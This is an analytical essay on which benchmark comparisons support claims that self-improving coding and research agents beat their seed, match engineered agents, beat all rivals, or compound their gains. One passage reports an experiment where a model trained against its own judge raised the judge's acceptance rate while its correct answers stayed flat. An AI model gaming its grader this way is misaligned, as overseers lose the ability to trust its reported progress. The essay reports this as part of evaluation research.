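# Which comparisons support which conclusions about agent self-improvement

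## How an agent improves itself and what the papers measure

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, in which it reads files, runs commands, and decides what to do next based on the results. Since 2023, several research groups have built agents that also edit their own code, test the edited version, and build on the versions that do well. Researchers call this self-improvement, or recursive self-improvement when each new version is edited to make the next. In their papers, these groups draw conclusions of very different strength from benchmark scores: that the agent beat the version it started from, that it matches agents written by engineers, that it beats the best agent available, or that its improvement keeps compounding. Evidence for one of these conclusions can be no evidence for another. To see why, readers need to know what a run rewrites,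 how it decides what to keep, and what the scores measure.

### The model and the code around it

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a model plus a scaffold. The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text. The scaffold, which many engineers call a "harness", is everything around it: the prompts, the tools the model can call, the memory that carries information from step to step, and the control logic that determines what happens after each reply. Developers can improve an agent by retraining the model, which is slow, or by editing the scaffold, which is quicker and easier to undo. The best-known self-improving agents edit the scaffold and keep the model frozen, largely because training takes so much computation.

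A scaffold can change an agent's score substantially. When an agent fixes a bug in a large codebase, the model can read and edit the code only through the scaffold's tools. If the editing tool replaces whole files, the model has to reproduce a thousand lines to change one, and it may break something in the other 999.

*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, shows how much a model's score can depend on its scaffold. On 731 programming tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini solved 38.3% under Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line, and 50.7% under Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The smaller GPT-5.4-nano went from 37.4% under Terminus-2 to 52.1% under Codex, and the full GPT-5.4 went from 50.5% to 54.7%. The full model's lead over nano was therefore 13 percentage points under Terminus-2 but less than 3 under Codex. A specialized scaffold doesn't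 always produce a higher score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% under Terminus-2, while Anthropic had reported 53.4%.

### One round of a run

A self-improvement run begins with a seed agent. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the seed has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The researchers kept it simple so that any improvement would be easy to see. The run then repeats one cycle 80 times.

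1. *Choose a parent.* An archive holds the seed and every working agent produced since. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. It never reaches zero, so a mediocre agent can still become a parent.
2. *Diagnose its failures.* The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature, such as a tool that edits single lines. The system hands this proposal back as a problem statement, in the same form as any other coding task.
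3. *Edit the code.* The improver, meaning the agent or procedure that proposes changes to the agent's code, writes the feature. In this system the parent is its own improver: the agent that solves coding tasks also rewrites its own repository.
4. *Score the child.* The new agent attempts 10 tasks, which mainly check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the archive's top two goes on to a set of 200.
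5. *Keep or discard it.* A child joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores below its parent. The rest go.

At the end the run returns the archive's top scorer, the final agent. The whole procedure took about two weeks on SWE-bench.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, use a stricter rule for keeping changes. Their system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that does machine-learning research, and it grades each candidate *a* by a plain average:

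*g(a) = (1/T) · Σ r(x̂ₜ)*

Here *T* is the number of tasks, *x̂ₜ* is the solution the agent submits for task *t*, and *r* is that solution's score on private data the agent never saw. The improver edits the incumbent, the candidate with the highest *g* so far, and a rewrite replaces the incumbent only if its *g* is higher. The run returns the agent with the highest grade at the end.

The two designs also differ in which agent does the editing, and this difference matters more for what they can prove. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a successful child may later serve as a parent and edit code itself, so gains in coding skill can carry over into later edits. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that a better score on coding benchmarks indicates a better ability to self-modify. In the main AIDE² run, the editor was a production agent built by engineers at Weco and running on Claude Opus 4.7,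 and it stayed the same throughout. It revised an agent that ran on a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, and each accepted rewrite became the next version to edit. A separate experiment then used a rewritten agent as the editor.

### The main systems

The names come from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Nobody can prove this about a language-model agent in practice, so the recent systems rely on tests.

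STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), starts with a program that asks a model to improve other programs, then applies that program to its own code. ADAS, short for Automated Design of Agentic Systems (2024), uses a fixed improver to write a series of new agents, with the scores of earlier agents as feedback. SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025), edits its own Python codebase, and the best version so far becomes the improver in the next round, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) adds an archive of earlier agents, so a run can return to an older one when the latest branch stalls. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) judges an agent's promise by how well its descendants perform, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine uses the agent's own score. Hyperagents (2026) puts the task-solving agent and the improver into one editable program, so a run can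 also rewrite the improver. AIDE² (2026) nests two loops, in which an outer agent rewrites an inner research agent and keeps a new version only if its score on hidden data rises.

### The benchmarks and their present standing

Most of the coding results come from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from resolved issues (bug reports and change requests) in 12 open-source Python projects, each paired with the code change that resolved it. An agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and it has to produce a patch. Hidden tests then grade the patch. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved, while others already passed and must still pass. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. The full set has 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from the web framework Django, as Willison (2026) notes in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard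 update*.

Few groups run all of SWE-bench. The SWE-bench team selected 300 of its tasks for SWE-bench Lite to make testing cheaper. For SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 with clear descriptions and fair tests. Lite is older than that review, so it can still contain the vague descriptions and over-strict tests that Verified was meant to remove. Self-improvement runs usually use even fewer tasks, because they must score dozens of agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's 60-task stage, each task is worth 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.2 on all 500 Verified tasks.

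Polyglot, the other common coding benchmark, comes from Paul Gauthier, the developer of the coding assistant Aider. It has 225 programming exercises in six languages, including C++, Rust and Python. The agent mostly writes a solution from scratch in one file, and tests determine whether it passes. On Gauthier's public leaderboard, a model may see the test results once and try again. Zhang and colleagues allowed no second try, so their Polyglot scores and the leaderboard's don't measure quite the same thing. AIDE² grades its candidates on machine-learning engineering, heuristic algorithms and the design of agent scaffolds rather than on any of these sets.

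SWE-bench Verified was the standard measure of AI coding for about eighteen months. Then OpenAI, its best-known sponsor, stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same, giving two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026).

One problem was faulty tests. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests require details that the task never mentions. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests check behavior that the task doesn't describe, as when a task describes one bug and the tests cover three. The flawed tasks number about 82, or one in six of the whole benchmark, and the review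 did not cover the remaining 362 tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark independently, had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks and their solutions in training. OpenAI used one model to elicit details of each task from three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or word-for-word parts of the problem description. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number.

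OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but retracted the recommendation five months later, in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that roughly 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Laboratories still quote both benchmarks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that Anthropic reported SWE-bench scores for Claude Opus 4.7 with a footnote about memorized problems, and that OpenAI published its audit findings without labels for individual tasks. Without those labels, outsiders can't rescore old results on the sound tasks.

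Even a sound test can pass code that isn't good enough to merge. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked project maintainers to review patches for 95 tasks without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers rejected many of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

Remembered solutions and faulty tests damage the self-improvement papers less than they damage a ranking of models. When the seed agent and the final agent run the same frozen model on the same tasks, remembered solutions help both and faulty tests hurt both, so the difference between their scores is more reliable than either score. These problems can still affect the difference, because an agent that has learned to make several attempts has more chances to produce a remembered fix or the one function name that the tests require. Comparisons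 between agents on different models are more exposed to both problems. OpenAI's audit is not direct evidence about the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the models OpenAI probed are newer. However, Zhang and colleagues thought SWE-bench was likely to be in models' training data, and they chose Polyglot partly because it is more obscure. The risk is probably smaller with Polyglot, but not zero, because its exercises are also public.

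### What a score belongs to

A benchmark score depends on the model, scaffold, task set and budget. The SWE-bench leaderboard lists complete systems of every kind and, separately, runs in which every model uses the same minimal scaffold. Only the second list compares models with each other. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026 and re-ran key models, scores rose significantly although the models hadn't changed. The number of tasks also varies. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines, while OpenAI's figure for GPT-5 covered 477 and Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 489.

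Budget is the easiest of the four to overlook. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects many methods that get better answers from an unchanged model by spending more computation on each question, through repeated attempts, search or checking. Suppose an agent solves a task 30% of the time. With three independent attempts and a perfect way of picking the right one, it would succeed 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³) without any new skill. The actual gain is smaller because real attempts are not independent and selection is imperfect, but self-improving agents do adopt this method. The Darwin Gödel Machine's changes to its own code included repeated attempts at a task and an extra model call to choose between them.

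Srikanth and colleagues gave every candidate the same dollar budget per task, covering both the model's tokens and the cost of running its solutions, so that no candidate could gain an advantage by spending more. An agent can still make three attempts, but all three must fit within that budget.

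## Four claims and the comparison each one needs

In papers on self-improving agents, the result usually appears in one sentence of the abstract, and the verb in it ("improves", "matches", "outperforms", "accelerates") stands for an inequality between scores. Writing out the inequality shows which agent the comparison needs.

### The claims as inequalities

Let *U(a)* be the expected score of agent *a*, which is the probability that it solves a task, averaged over a set of tasks. An agent that solves the same 30 of 60 tasks every time and an agent with a 50% chance of solving each of the 60 both have *U* = 50%. A published score estimates *U* from a limited number of attempts, so it can differ from *U* by chance.

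*U* has no meaning until the researchers declare a task set, a model and a budget, because changing any of them can reverse a comparison. In *RSI-Env* (2026), which introduces a test environment for self-improvement, whether the final agent beat its seed depended on the task set. The agent, built on the model Qwen3.8-27B, spent about 29 hours improving itself with no particular skill set as the goal. It scored 8.0 points above its seed on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 3.3 points above it on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. But it scored 3.4 points below the seed on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and 4.8 points below it on the short factual questions of SimpleQA.

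The declaration should also name the grader. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained against its own judge. The judge accepted 72% of answers at first and 94% later, while the share that exactly matched the hidden solutions stayed at 20%. The experiment therefore shows an improvement in *U* only if *U* is defined by that judge instead of by correct answers.

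With the conditions declared, the four claims are as follows.

Gain over the seed: the final agent scores higher than the agent the run started from.

*U(final) > U(seed)*

Parity with engineers: the final agent scores no worse than a reference agent by more than a margin *δ*.

*U(final) ≥ U(reference) − δ*

The margin *δ* is the largest shortfall that researchers would still call a match, and they have to state it before they see the scores. An agent that scores 46 matches a reference agent that scores 50 if *δ* is 5 but not if *δ* is 3, so researchers who pick the margin afterwards can nearly always find a match.

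Superiority means the final agent scores higher than every agent in *A*, the set of agents that the researchers could have run on the same tasks at a stated date, however those agents were made.

*U(final) > max U(a), for all a in A*

The seed and the reference agent both belong to *A*. If every agent in the comparison uses the same model, the maximum covers only scaffolds for that model, so the conclusion is about scaffolds. A claim to beat the best agent of any kind requires a comparison in which each rival runs on its own model.

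Compounding: later improvers produce larger gains than earlier ones from the same start, and the differences grow. Let *I₀*, *I₁*, *I₂* and so on be the improvers from successive rounds. Give each of them the same starting agent *s* and the same search budget, and let *G(I)* be the expected score of the agent that improver *I* returns, minus *U(s)*. Compounding over a stated number of rounds means that

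*G(I₀) > 0 and 0 < G(I₁) − G(I₀) < G(I₂) − G(I₁) < …*

Suppose four successive improvers add 4, 5, 7 and 10 points to the same agent. The differences are 1, 2 and 3, so the improvement compounds. If they add 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 points, each improver is still better than the last, but by less each time, so the improvement doesn't compound. If they all add 4, the improver hasn't changed, although the scores in a run that used it four times in a row might still rise steadily from 20 to 36. The claim therefore needs a swap test, which separates these cases by giving every improver the same starting agent.

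The inequality requires at least two differences, so researchers need at least three improvers to show growth. A single swap test can only show that one improver is better than another. Benchmark scores also stop at 100%, so a claim of compounding on such a benchmark can only cover a limited number of rounds. For example, suppose the starting agent scores 20%, the first gain is 2 points, and the first difference is 1 point and then doubles every round. After six differences the gain is 65 points, and a seventh would raise it to 129, but only 80 points are available.

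Without the condition *G(I₀) > 0*, successive improvers that lower the agent's score by 10 points, then 9, then 7 would count as compounding, because each does less damage than the one before. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which covers robots and other embodied systems, similarly requires the revised improver to have a positive gain of its own, as well as an advantage over the old one, to support a claim of beneficial recursive improvement.

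### The baseline for each claim

| Claim | Baseline it needs | Comparisons that look sufficient but are not |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over the seed | The seed, rerun on held-out tasks with the same model and a matched budget | A higher development score; a count of accepted changes; an old seed score from a different model or budget |
| Parity | A reference agent, run under the same conditions, with the margin stated in advance | A large gain over the seed; a leaderboard score for the reference agent; "no significant difference" on a few dozen tasks |
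| Superiority | The strongest agent available at a stated date, with the seed among the candidates | A win over one reference agent; a win over the agents that happen to be on a leaderboard |
| Compounding | Each earlier improver, given the same starting agent and budget, over at least three successive improvers | A rising or accelerating score curve; the ability to edit the improver; one swap test; a frozen-improver control alone |

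Several entries in the last column come from Chen and colleagues, who list both sufficient and insufficient evidence for each claim. On compounding, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* also cautions against dividing one final score by the number of rounds and calling the result an improvement rate. This average doesn't show whether later rounds added more than earlier ones.

A borrowed leaderboard score deserves its place in the parity row even when it is perfectly accurate. Suppose the researchers run the final agent under their own conditions and take the reference agent's score from a page where it ran under different ones. The difference between the two numbers is then

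*[U(final) − U(reference)] + [U(reference) − U′(reference)]*

where *U* stands for the researchers' conditions and *U′* for the leaderboard's. The second bracket contains only the reference agent, measured twice. If a larger budget would have given the reference agent 4 more points, the final agent receives those 4 points as a present.

### What a gain over the seed contains

Most of the papers lead with the gain over the seed, and the same device of adding and subtracting one score shows what that gain is made of. Subtract *U(reference)* from *U(final) − U(seed)*, add it back, and regroup:

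*U(final) − U(seed) = [U(final) − U(reference)] + [U(reference) − U(seed)]*

The identity holds for any three agents, provided all three scores come from the same tasks, model and budget. The second bracket is the lead the engineers' agent had over the seed before the run began. It doesn't involve the final agent, so it measures only how weak the seed was, and the researchers determine it when they choose the seed.

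Two invented runs show how much difference this makes. In both, the reference agent scores 50 and the best available agent 60.

| | Seed | Final | Final − seed | Final − reference | Reference − seed | Final − best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 20 | 50 | +30 | 0 | +30 | −10 |
| Run B | 48 | 52 | +4 | +2 | +2 | −8 |

Run A's agent improved from 20 to 50, which only brought it level with the reference agent that engineers had already built. Run B's agent improved from 48 to 52, beating the reference agent by 2 points. Run B therefore supports a stronger conclusion than Run A, despite its smaller gain. Neither run supports a claim of superiority, because both agents finished well short of 60.

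Ratios exaggerate the effect. If the researchers in run A had started from a seed that scored 5 and still reached 50, they could have reported a tenfold improvement with the same final agent. For the same final score, the ratio grows without limit as the seed's score approaches zero.

In run A, the improver rebuilt 30 points' worth of engineering with no engineer involved, and for a team with no good agent of its own, that may be the result that counts. The weak seed also left the run more to improve, so a different seed might have led to a different final agent. But much of that improvement consists of tools and tricks that the improver's model has probably read about, since many of them are published. Run A therefore shows that the improver can recover known methods, and the interesting number would be how much that cost. Run B's 2-point lead is about one task out of 60, so the researchers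 would need a much larger test before anyone relied on it.

A weak seed can be a sensible choice, as it was in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agent in *RSI-Env* also starts from a "deliberately minimal harness". The 8.0-point gain on GPQA Diamond is therefore a gain over a minimal scaffold, and by itself it doesn't show how the final agent compares with an engineered one.

Self-improvement doesn't always produce a gain over the seed, either. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark of self-improvement in data-driven scientific research, compares four agent systems before and after they evolve, on 20 test tasks from four domains. Of the 24 evolved versions, 12 did worse overall than the version they started from, and the changes ranged from −3.34% to +2.62%. All six evolved versions of EvoScientist improved, while all six of SIA-H got worse. Every evolved version did worse than its starting version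 on at least 8 of the 20 tasks. Some did worse on 12 tasks but still improved overall, because a few large gains outweighed many smaller losses. Since *U* is an average, a claim of a gain over the seed can be true even when the agent got worse on most tasks.

### Which claims entail which

Superiority is the only one of the four claims that implies any of the others. If the seed belongs to *A*, then *U(seed)* can't exceed the maximum of *U* over *A*, so an agent that beats the maximum also beats the seed. For the same reason, the agent has parity with any reference agent in *A*, at any margin, including zero.

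The condition that the seed belongs to *A* can fail without anyone noticing. For example, a company might start a run from its own unpublished agent, which scores 62, when the best agent on the public leaderboard scores 60. If the run returns an agent that scores 61, that agent beats every agent on the leaderboard but is worse than its own seed. Running the seed along with the rivals fixes this and requires one more evaluation.

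Parity with a reference agent doesn't imply a gain over the seed. If the reference agent scores 50, the seed 55 and the final agent 50, the researchers can truthfully write that their self-improved agent matches human engineering, although the run made the agent 5 points worse. Parity implies a gain only if the seed trailed the reference agent by more than the margin δ, that is, if *U(seed) < U(reference) − δ*. The sentence "self-improvement produced an agent that matches human-engineered ones" therefore combines two claims and needs two baselines. The reader needs the seed's score to tell whether the run improved the agent, and the reference agent's score to tell whether the result matches human engineering.

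A gain over the seed does not imply that the final agent matches or beats the reference agent. If the final agent in run A had scored 40, it would still have gained 20 points but trailed the reference agent by 10.

A claim of compounding is about improvers and doesn't establish how good any agent is. Suppose that three successive improvers, each given a starting agent that scores 20, return agents that score 22, 23 and 25. The gains are 2, 3 and 5, and the differences between them are 1 and 2, so the improvement compounds over these rounds. Yet all three agents are at least 25 points behind a reference agent that scores 50. If the starting agent was the seed, the results show that these improvers can produce agents that beat the seed, but those agents are newly made, and the final agent of the original run may be a different agent. If the researchers used some other starting agent, the results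 don't show that the improvers can beat the seed.

Gains in the agent also don't show that the improver got better. An improver that never changes can produce an agent that beats the seed, the reference agent and every available rival, as long as it keeps finding useful edits. The main AIDE² run had a fixed editor, so its own scores could not show better editing.

A gain over the seed and superiority are the same claim when the seed is the best available agent, because the maximum over *A* then equals *U(seed)* and the two inequalities are identical. Suppose a third run starts from the agent at 60 and ends at 62. Its gain of 2 points is the smallest of the three runs, but it establishes a gain over the seed, parity with the reference agent and superiority over everything available. Each point of gain is stronger evidence when the run has less to rediscover. If a stronger agent appears during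 the run, which can take weeks, a comparison with the seed supports superiority only as of the day the run started.

A similar but weaker coincidence occurs when the seed is also the reference agent. The bracketed term for the seed's weakness is then zero, so the whole gain over the seed is a gain over the engineers' work.

### Two published schemes

Chen and colleagues use a different scheme with five claims, which they developed to code 114 published studies. The product claim is that the final system beats the initial one under a fixed evaluation budget. The accumulation claim is that performance on a fixed set of held-out tasks rises across the versions that the run keeps. The repeatability claim is that the whole run produces gains again when researchers restart it from the same point. The improver gain claim is that a later improver produces better new versions than an earlier one when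 both have the same starting system and budget. The compounding claim is that improver gains themselves grow.

The paper calls these claims "distinct rather than nested" for two reasons. A run can produce a gain every time researchers repeat it without improving at every round. A later improver can also beat an earlier one from a common start even if the original run never built up gains. Both points hold, but two of the claims are nested. The paper defines compounding as an extension of the improver gain, so a study that establishes compounding also establishes an improver gain.

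The scheme's product claim is the gain over the seed. Parity and superiority have no separate row because the scheme sorts claims by whether they concern the finished system or the process that made it, and gain, parity and superiority all concern the finished system. The choice of what to compare against, called the comparator, is a separate matter. The scheme's comparator is the gain available from the same resources without recursion: many independent attempts with the best one kept, a fixed improver that makes the same number of proposals, or a larger search with the initial system. This tests whether the self-improvement loop was a good use of the computation, but not whether the final agent is as good as one that engineers built. A loop could start from a seed that scores 20, beat all three alternatives, and finish at 40, still below the engineered agent.

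Conversely, none of the four inequalities corresponds to accumulation or repeatability. Repeatability bears on all four because it changes what a claim is about. "This agent beats its seed" is a claim about one program, which a good test of that program can settle. "This method produces agents that beat their seeds" is about an average over runs, and a single run provides only one sample. Authors easily move from the first claim to the second, often within a paragraph.

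The other scheme comes from *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey by Hao Wu and colleagues that Chen and colleagues take as one of their starting points. It separates task gains, retention and transfer, and improver gains. Task gains correspond to the product claim. Retention and transfer concern what a system keeps from its experience and whether it still helps later or elsewhere. Showing an improver gain requires a paired probe, in which an earlier and a later improver work on the same starting states with the same budget. The survey also calls for protected test tasks, repeated runs and controls with matched resources. It has only one category for task gains, so an agent that has just overtaken a weak seed falls into the same class as one that has overtaken every rival. Both schemes treat the improvement process more carefully than the four inequalities do, but they are less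 specific about which system the agent is compared with.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a robotics proposal, uses two baselines to test claims about the improver. A successor may score higher because it has accumulated more experience or started from a stronger system, with no better method of improvement. In the proposed test, an improver revises itself twice, once with its newly acquired knowledge and once with its knowledge frozen at the earlier state. The revision that used the new knowledge has to beat both the frozen-knowledge revision and the original improver, and the researchers judge each improver by the results of fresh, matched learners. Beating the original improver shows that the revision is better, and beating the frozen-knowledge revision shows that the new knowledge made the difference.

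A single study can also test several claims separately. Srikanth and colleagues set out four conditions before describing their AIDE² results. The run had to produce several new best agents, because one lucky rewrite can't show that the loop keeps finding improvements. Every agent had to work within the same budget. The gains had to carry over to tasks not used for selection. Finally, the final agents had to be compared with a strong baseline, a production agent developed by the company's engineers that performs competitively on a separate benchmark of AI research tasks. The first condition bears on accumulation, the next two make a gain over the seed trustworthy, and the comparison with the production agent tests parity. None of these conditions tests the improver, which the researchers examined in a separate experiment.

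## Gains over the agent's own starting version

A fair comparison with the starting version can show that a run improved the agent. This is worth checking because half of the evolved agents in *RecurSciBench* did worse than the versions they started from. The size of the gain is harder to interpret because it partly reflects how weak the starting version was, and in published runs this effect can be large.

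### From 20% to 50% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.0% to 50.0% in 80 iterations. It used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the October 2024 version, both to solve the tasks and to rewrite the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues call the starting agent, which had one shell tool and one file tool, "intentionally lightweight".

Anthropic had already tested the same model in an agent with the same basic design: a prompt, a bash tool for shell commands and an edit tool for files. That agent scored 49% on all 500 tasks of the benchmark. Anthropic kept the scaffold small so that the model could choose its own approach to each task.

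Two small scaffolds around the same model therefore scored 20% and 49%, and a run that cost about $22,000 brought the weaker one up to the level of the stronger. With Anthropic's agent as the reference, the gain splits like this:

*50 − 20 = (50 − 49) + (49 − 20) = 1 + 29*

Of the 30 points, 29 are the distance between the seed and a scaffold that already existed.

The sum is only approximate, because the two scores come from different tasks. Zhang and colleagues used subsets of up to 200 tasks, all from three projects (Django, Sphinx and Astropy), while SWE-bench as a whole draws on 12. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent running the same Claude model, solved 53.0% of the 500 tasks and 51.0% of the 200. If Anthropic's agent also lost 2 points on the smaller set, it would score 47% there. The final agent would then lead it by 3 points, and the weakness of the seed would account for the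 other 27 points of the gain. A 3-point lead is six tasks out of 200, and chance alone moves a score near 50% by about 3.5 points either way on a set of that size. With or without the correction, the final agent has no clear lead over Anthropic's, and the weakness of the seed accounts for at least nine-tenths of the gain.

### What the run rediscovered

The two scaffolds differ most visibly in their edit tools. The seed's tool can show files only in full and change them only by overwriting them. Anthropic's engineers tried several ways for a model to specify an edit and found string replacement the most reliable. The model gives both the old and the new text, and the tool replaces the old text with the new if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise the model gets an error and can try again.

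The seed's tool looks like a cut-down copy of Anthropic's edit tool. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet 在 SWE-bench Verified 上的性能突破*, a Chinese translation of Anthropic's post, keeps the original English description of that tool, and the seed's description matches several lines almost word for word. Both tools list directories two levels deep, and both refuse to create a file that already exists. The seed's version lacks string replacement and undo. Its description adds a line stating that the tool supports no partial edits or partial viewing, so the improver could read about these missing features in the file it had to improve.

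Two of the six changes that led to the final agent fill these gaps. One lets the model view a range of lines. The other replaces whole-file overwriting with string replacement, following Anthropic's rule that the old text must occur exactly once.

| | Seed of the Darwin Gödel Machine | Anthropic's scaffold | Final agent on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing a file | Whole file | Whole file or a range of lines | Whole file or a range of lines |
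| Changing a file | Overwrite all of it | Replace one exact string | Replace one exact string |
| Inserting text, undoing an edit | No | Yes | No |
| Attempts at a task | One | One | Up to three |

The table gives Anthropic's edit tool as released to outside developers in March 2025. Willison (2025), in *13th March 2025*, lists its five commands: view, string replacement, create, insert and undo. The Darwin Gödel Machine's separate run on Polyglot produced all five under the same names. The parameters of its insert command, `insert_line` and `new_str`, also match those in Anthropic's *Text editor tool* documentation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code in both runs, and its training data probably included this interface or something close to it. Zhang and colleagues write that the system "discovered" better tools, but for the edit tool "recalled" may be more accurate.

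The other four changes have no counterpart in Anthropic's scaffold:

- The agent checks its patch and tries again if the patch is empty or changes only test files.
- It summarizes the older part of a conversation that has outgrown the model's context window.
- It writes up to three candidate patches, runs the project's existing tests on each, and asks a model to choose if several tie.
- It shows each new attempt the earlier patches and their test results.

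Most of these changes make the agent do more work per task, so the seed and the final agent didn't run on a matched budget. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run. Some of the 30 points may therefore come from extra attempts, although these didn't put the final agent clearly ahead of Anthropic's simpler one. The extra attempts may add little, or the final agent may still have lacked something that Anthropic's had, such as a prompt that suggests how to work through a task or carefully tested tool descriptions. Only running both agents on the same tasks could show which explanation is right.

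The run also had a better starting point than a score of 20% suggests. The seed's main file already imported `score_tie_breaker`, a function that chooses between candidate patches, and the codebase could find and run a project's tests, but the seed used neither when solving tasks. The change that introduced three candidate patches connected parts that the researchers had already written.

The agent also had help diagnosing what went wrong. The method has each parent analyze its own failures, but in the experiments OpenAI's o1 model read the logs and wrote the proposals. Its prompt included the agent's code and the hidden tests for the failed task. Zhang and colleagues manually checked the logs and code changes and found no sign of hard-coded solutions, and the six changes are general, which supports that finding. But the 30-point gain came from the agent combined with a codebase that contained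 useful, unused parts and a second model that had access to the hidden tests.

The claim of a gain over the seed still holds. The final agent is far better than the seed, and no engineer wrote the changes. But in going from 20% to 50%, the agent was catching up with a scaffold that engineers had already built for the same model.

### The same two agents on other models

Zhang and colleagues also ran the seed and the final agent on two models that the search had not used, with 200 tasks for each. They changed only the model and kept each agent's code the same.

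| Model | Seed | Final agent | Gain in points | Final ÷ seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), used in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 | 2.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 | 3.1 |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 | 1.4 |

The final agent beats the seed on all three models, which is good evidence that the run did not merely tune the scaffold to one model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalize across models, which is right about their direction but not their size. The gain is four times as large on Claude 3.7 Sonnet as on o3-mini, even though both comparisons use the same two programs.

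The seed scores explain part of this. With the seed, the three models score within 4 points of each other, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes last, behind its predecessor. With the final agent, their scores span 26.5 points. The seed's tools seem to have held all three models to roughly the same level, and replacing them helped the strongest model most. The reason o3-mini gained so little is less clear. It may be worse at long tasks of this kind, or the new scaffold may suit Claude models, since a Claude model wrote it.

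A gain can also nearly disappear when the agent runs on a different model. On Polyglot, the run used o3-mini to solve the tasks. The final agent beat the seed by 16.5 points with that model, but by only 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both Claude models already scored above 30% with the seed, so the seed was adequate for them but weak for o3-mini.

Whether a seed agent is weak or strong depends on the model it runs on. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the SWE-bench Verified table of Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, with a score of 97.0%. It ran in mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop that gives the model only a shell. Solutions memorized in training may have raised the score, but a self-improvement run starting from that agent could add at most 3 points, however good its improver was.

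### The Huxley-Gödel Machine from two seeds

A direct way to test the seed's influence is to run one method from a weak seed and again from a strong one, keeping everything else the same. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They ran their system from two seeds, with GPT-5-mini solving the tasks in both runs. The gain from the stronger seed was half the gain from the weaker one, but the runs differed in more than the seed.

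| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Seed's tools | Bash and whole-file edit tool | Bash only |
| Time limit | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| Task set | 60 tasks | 500 tasks |
| Search budget | 800 evaluations | 8,000 evaluations |
| Seed's score | 40.0% (24 tasks) | 53.2% (266 tasks) |
| Final agent's score | 56.7% (34 tasks) | 61.4% (307 tasks) |
| Gain | 16.7 points | 8.2 points |

The first seed agent is the Darwin Gödel Machine's, with small changes such as a time limit. For the second run, Wang and colleagues removed the edit tool to leave the agent with fewer built-in assumptions. They also raised the time limit from one hour to five so that strong but slow agents would not run out of time.

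Surprisingly, the seed without the whole-file edit tool scored 13.2 points higher than the seed with it. The tool may have done more harm than good by leading the model to rewrite long files that it could have changed with a short shell command. Alternatively, the extra four hours may explain the whole gain. The task sets could also account for some of the difference, since the 60 tasks come only from Django and Sphinx, while the 500 come from the full range of projects. Nobody ran the two seeds on the same tasks, so the data cannot separate these explanations.

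The same problem affects the comparison between the gains. Wang and colleagues remark that a stronger starting agent is harder to improve, and the smaller gain fits that. But the second run's larger search budget should have increased the gain. Under their rule for when to create a new agent, that run would produce roughly 220 agents, compared with roughly 55 in the first. It still gained only half as much, which suggests that the strength of the starting agent mattered a good deal. The change of tasks may have mattered too, but two runs aren't enough to tell how much.

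As with the invented runs A and B, the gain of 41 tasks out of 500 is more informative than the gain of 10 out of 60, although it is smaller as a percentage.

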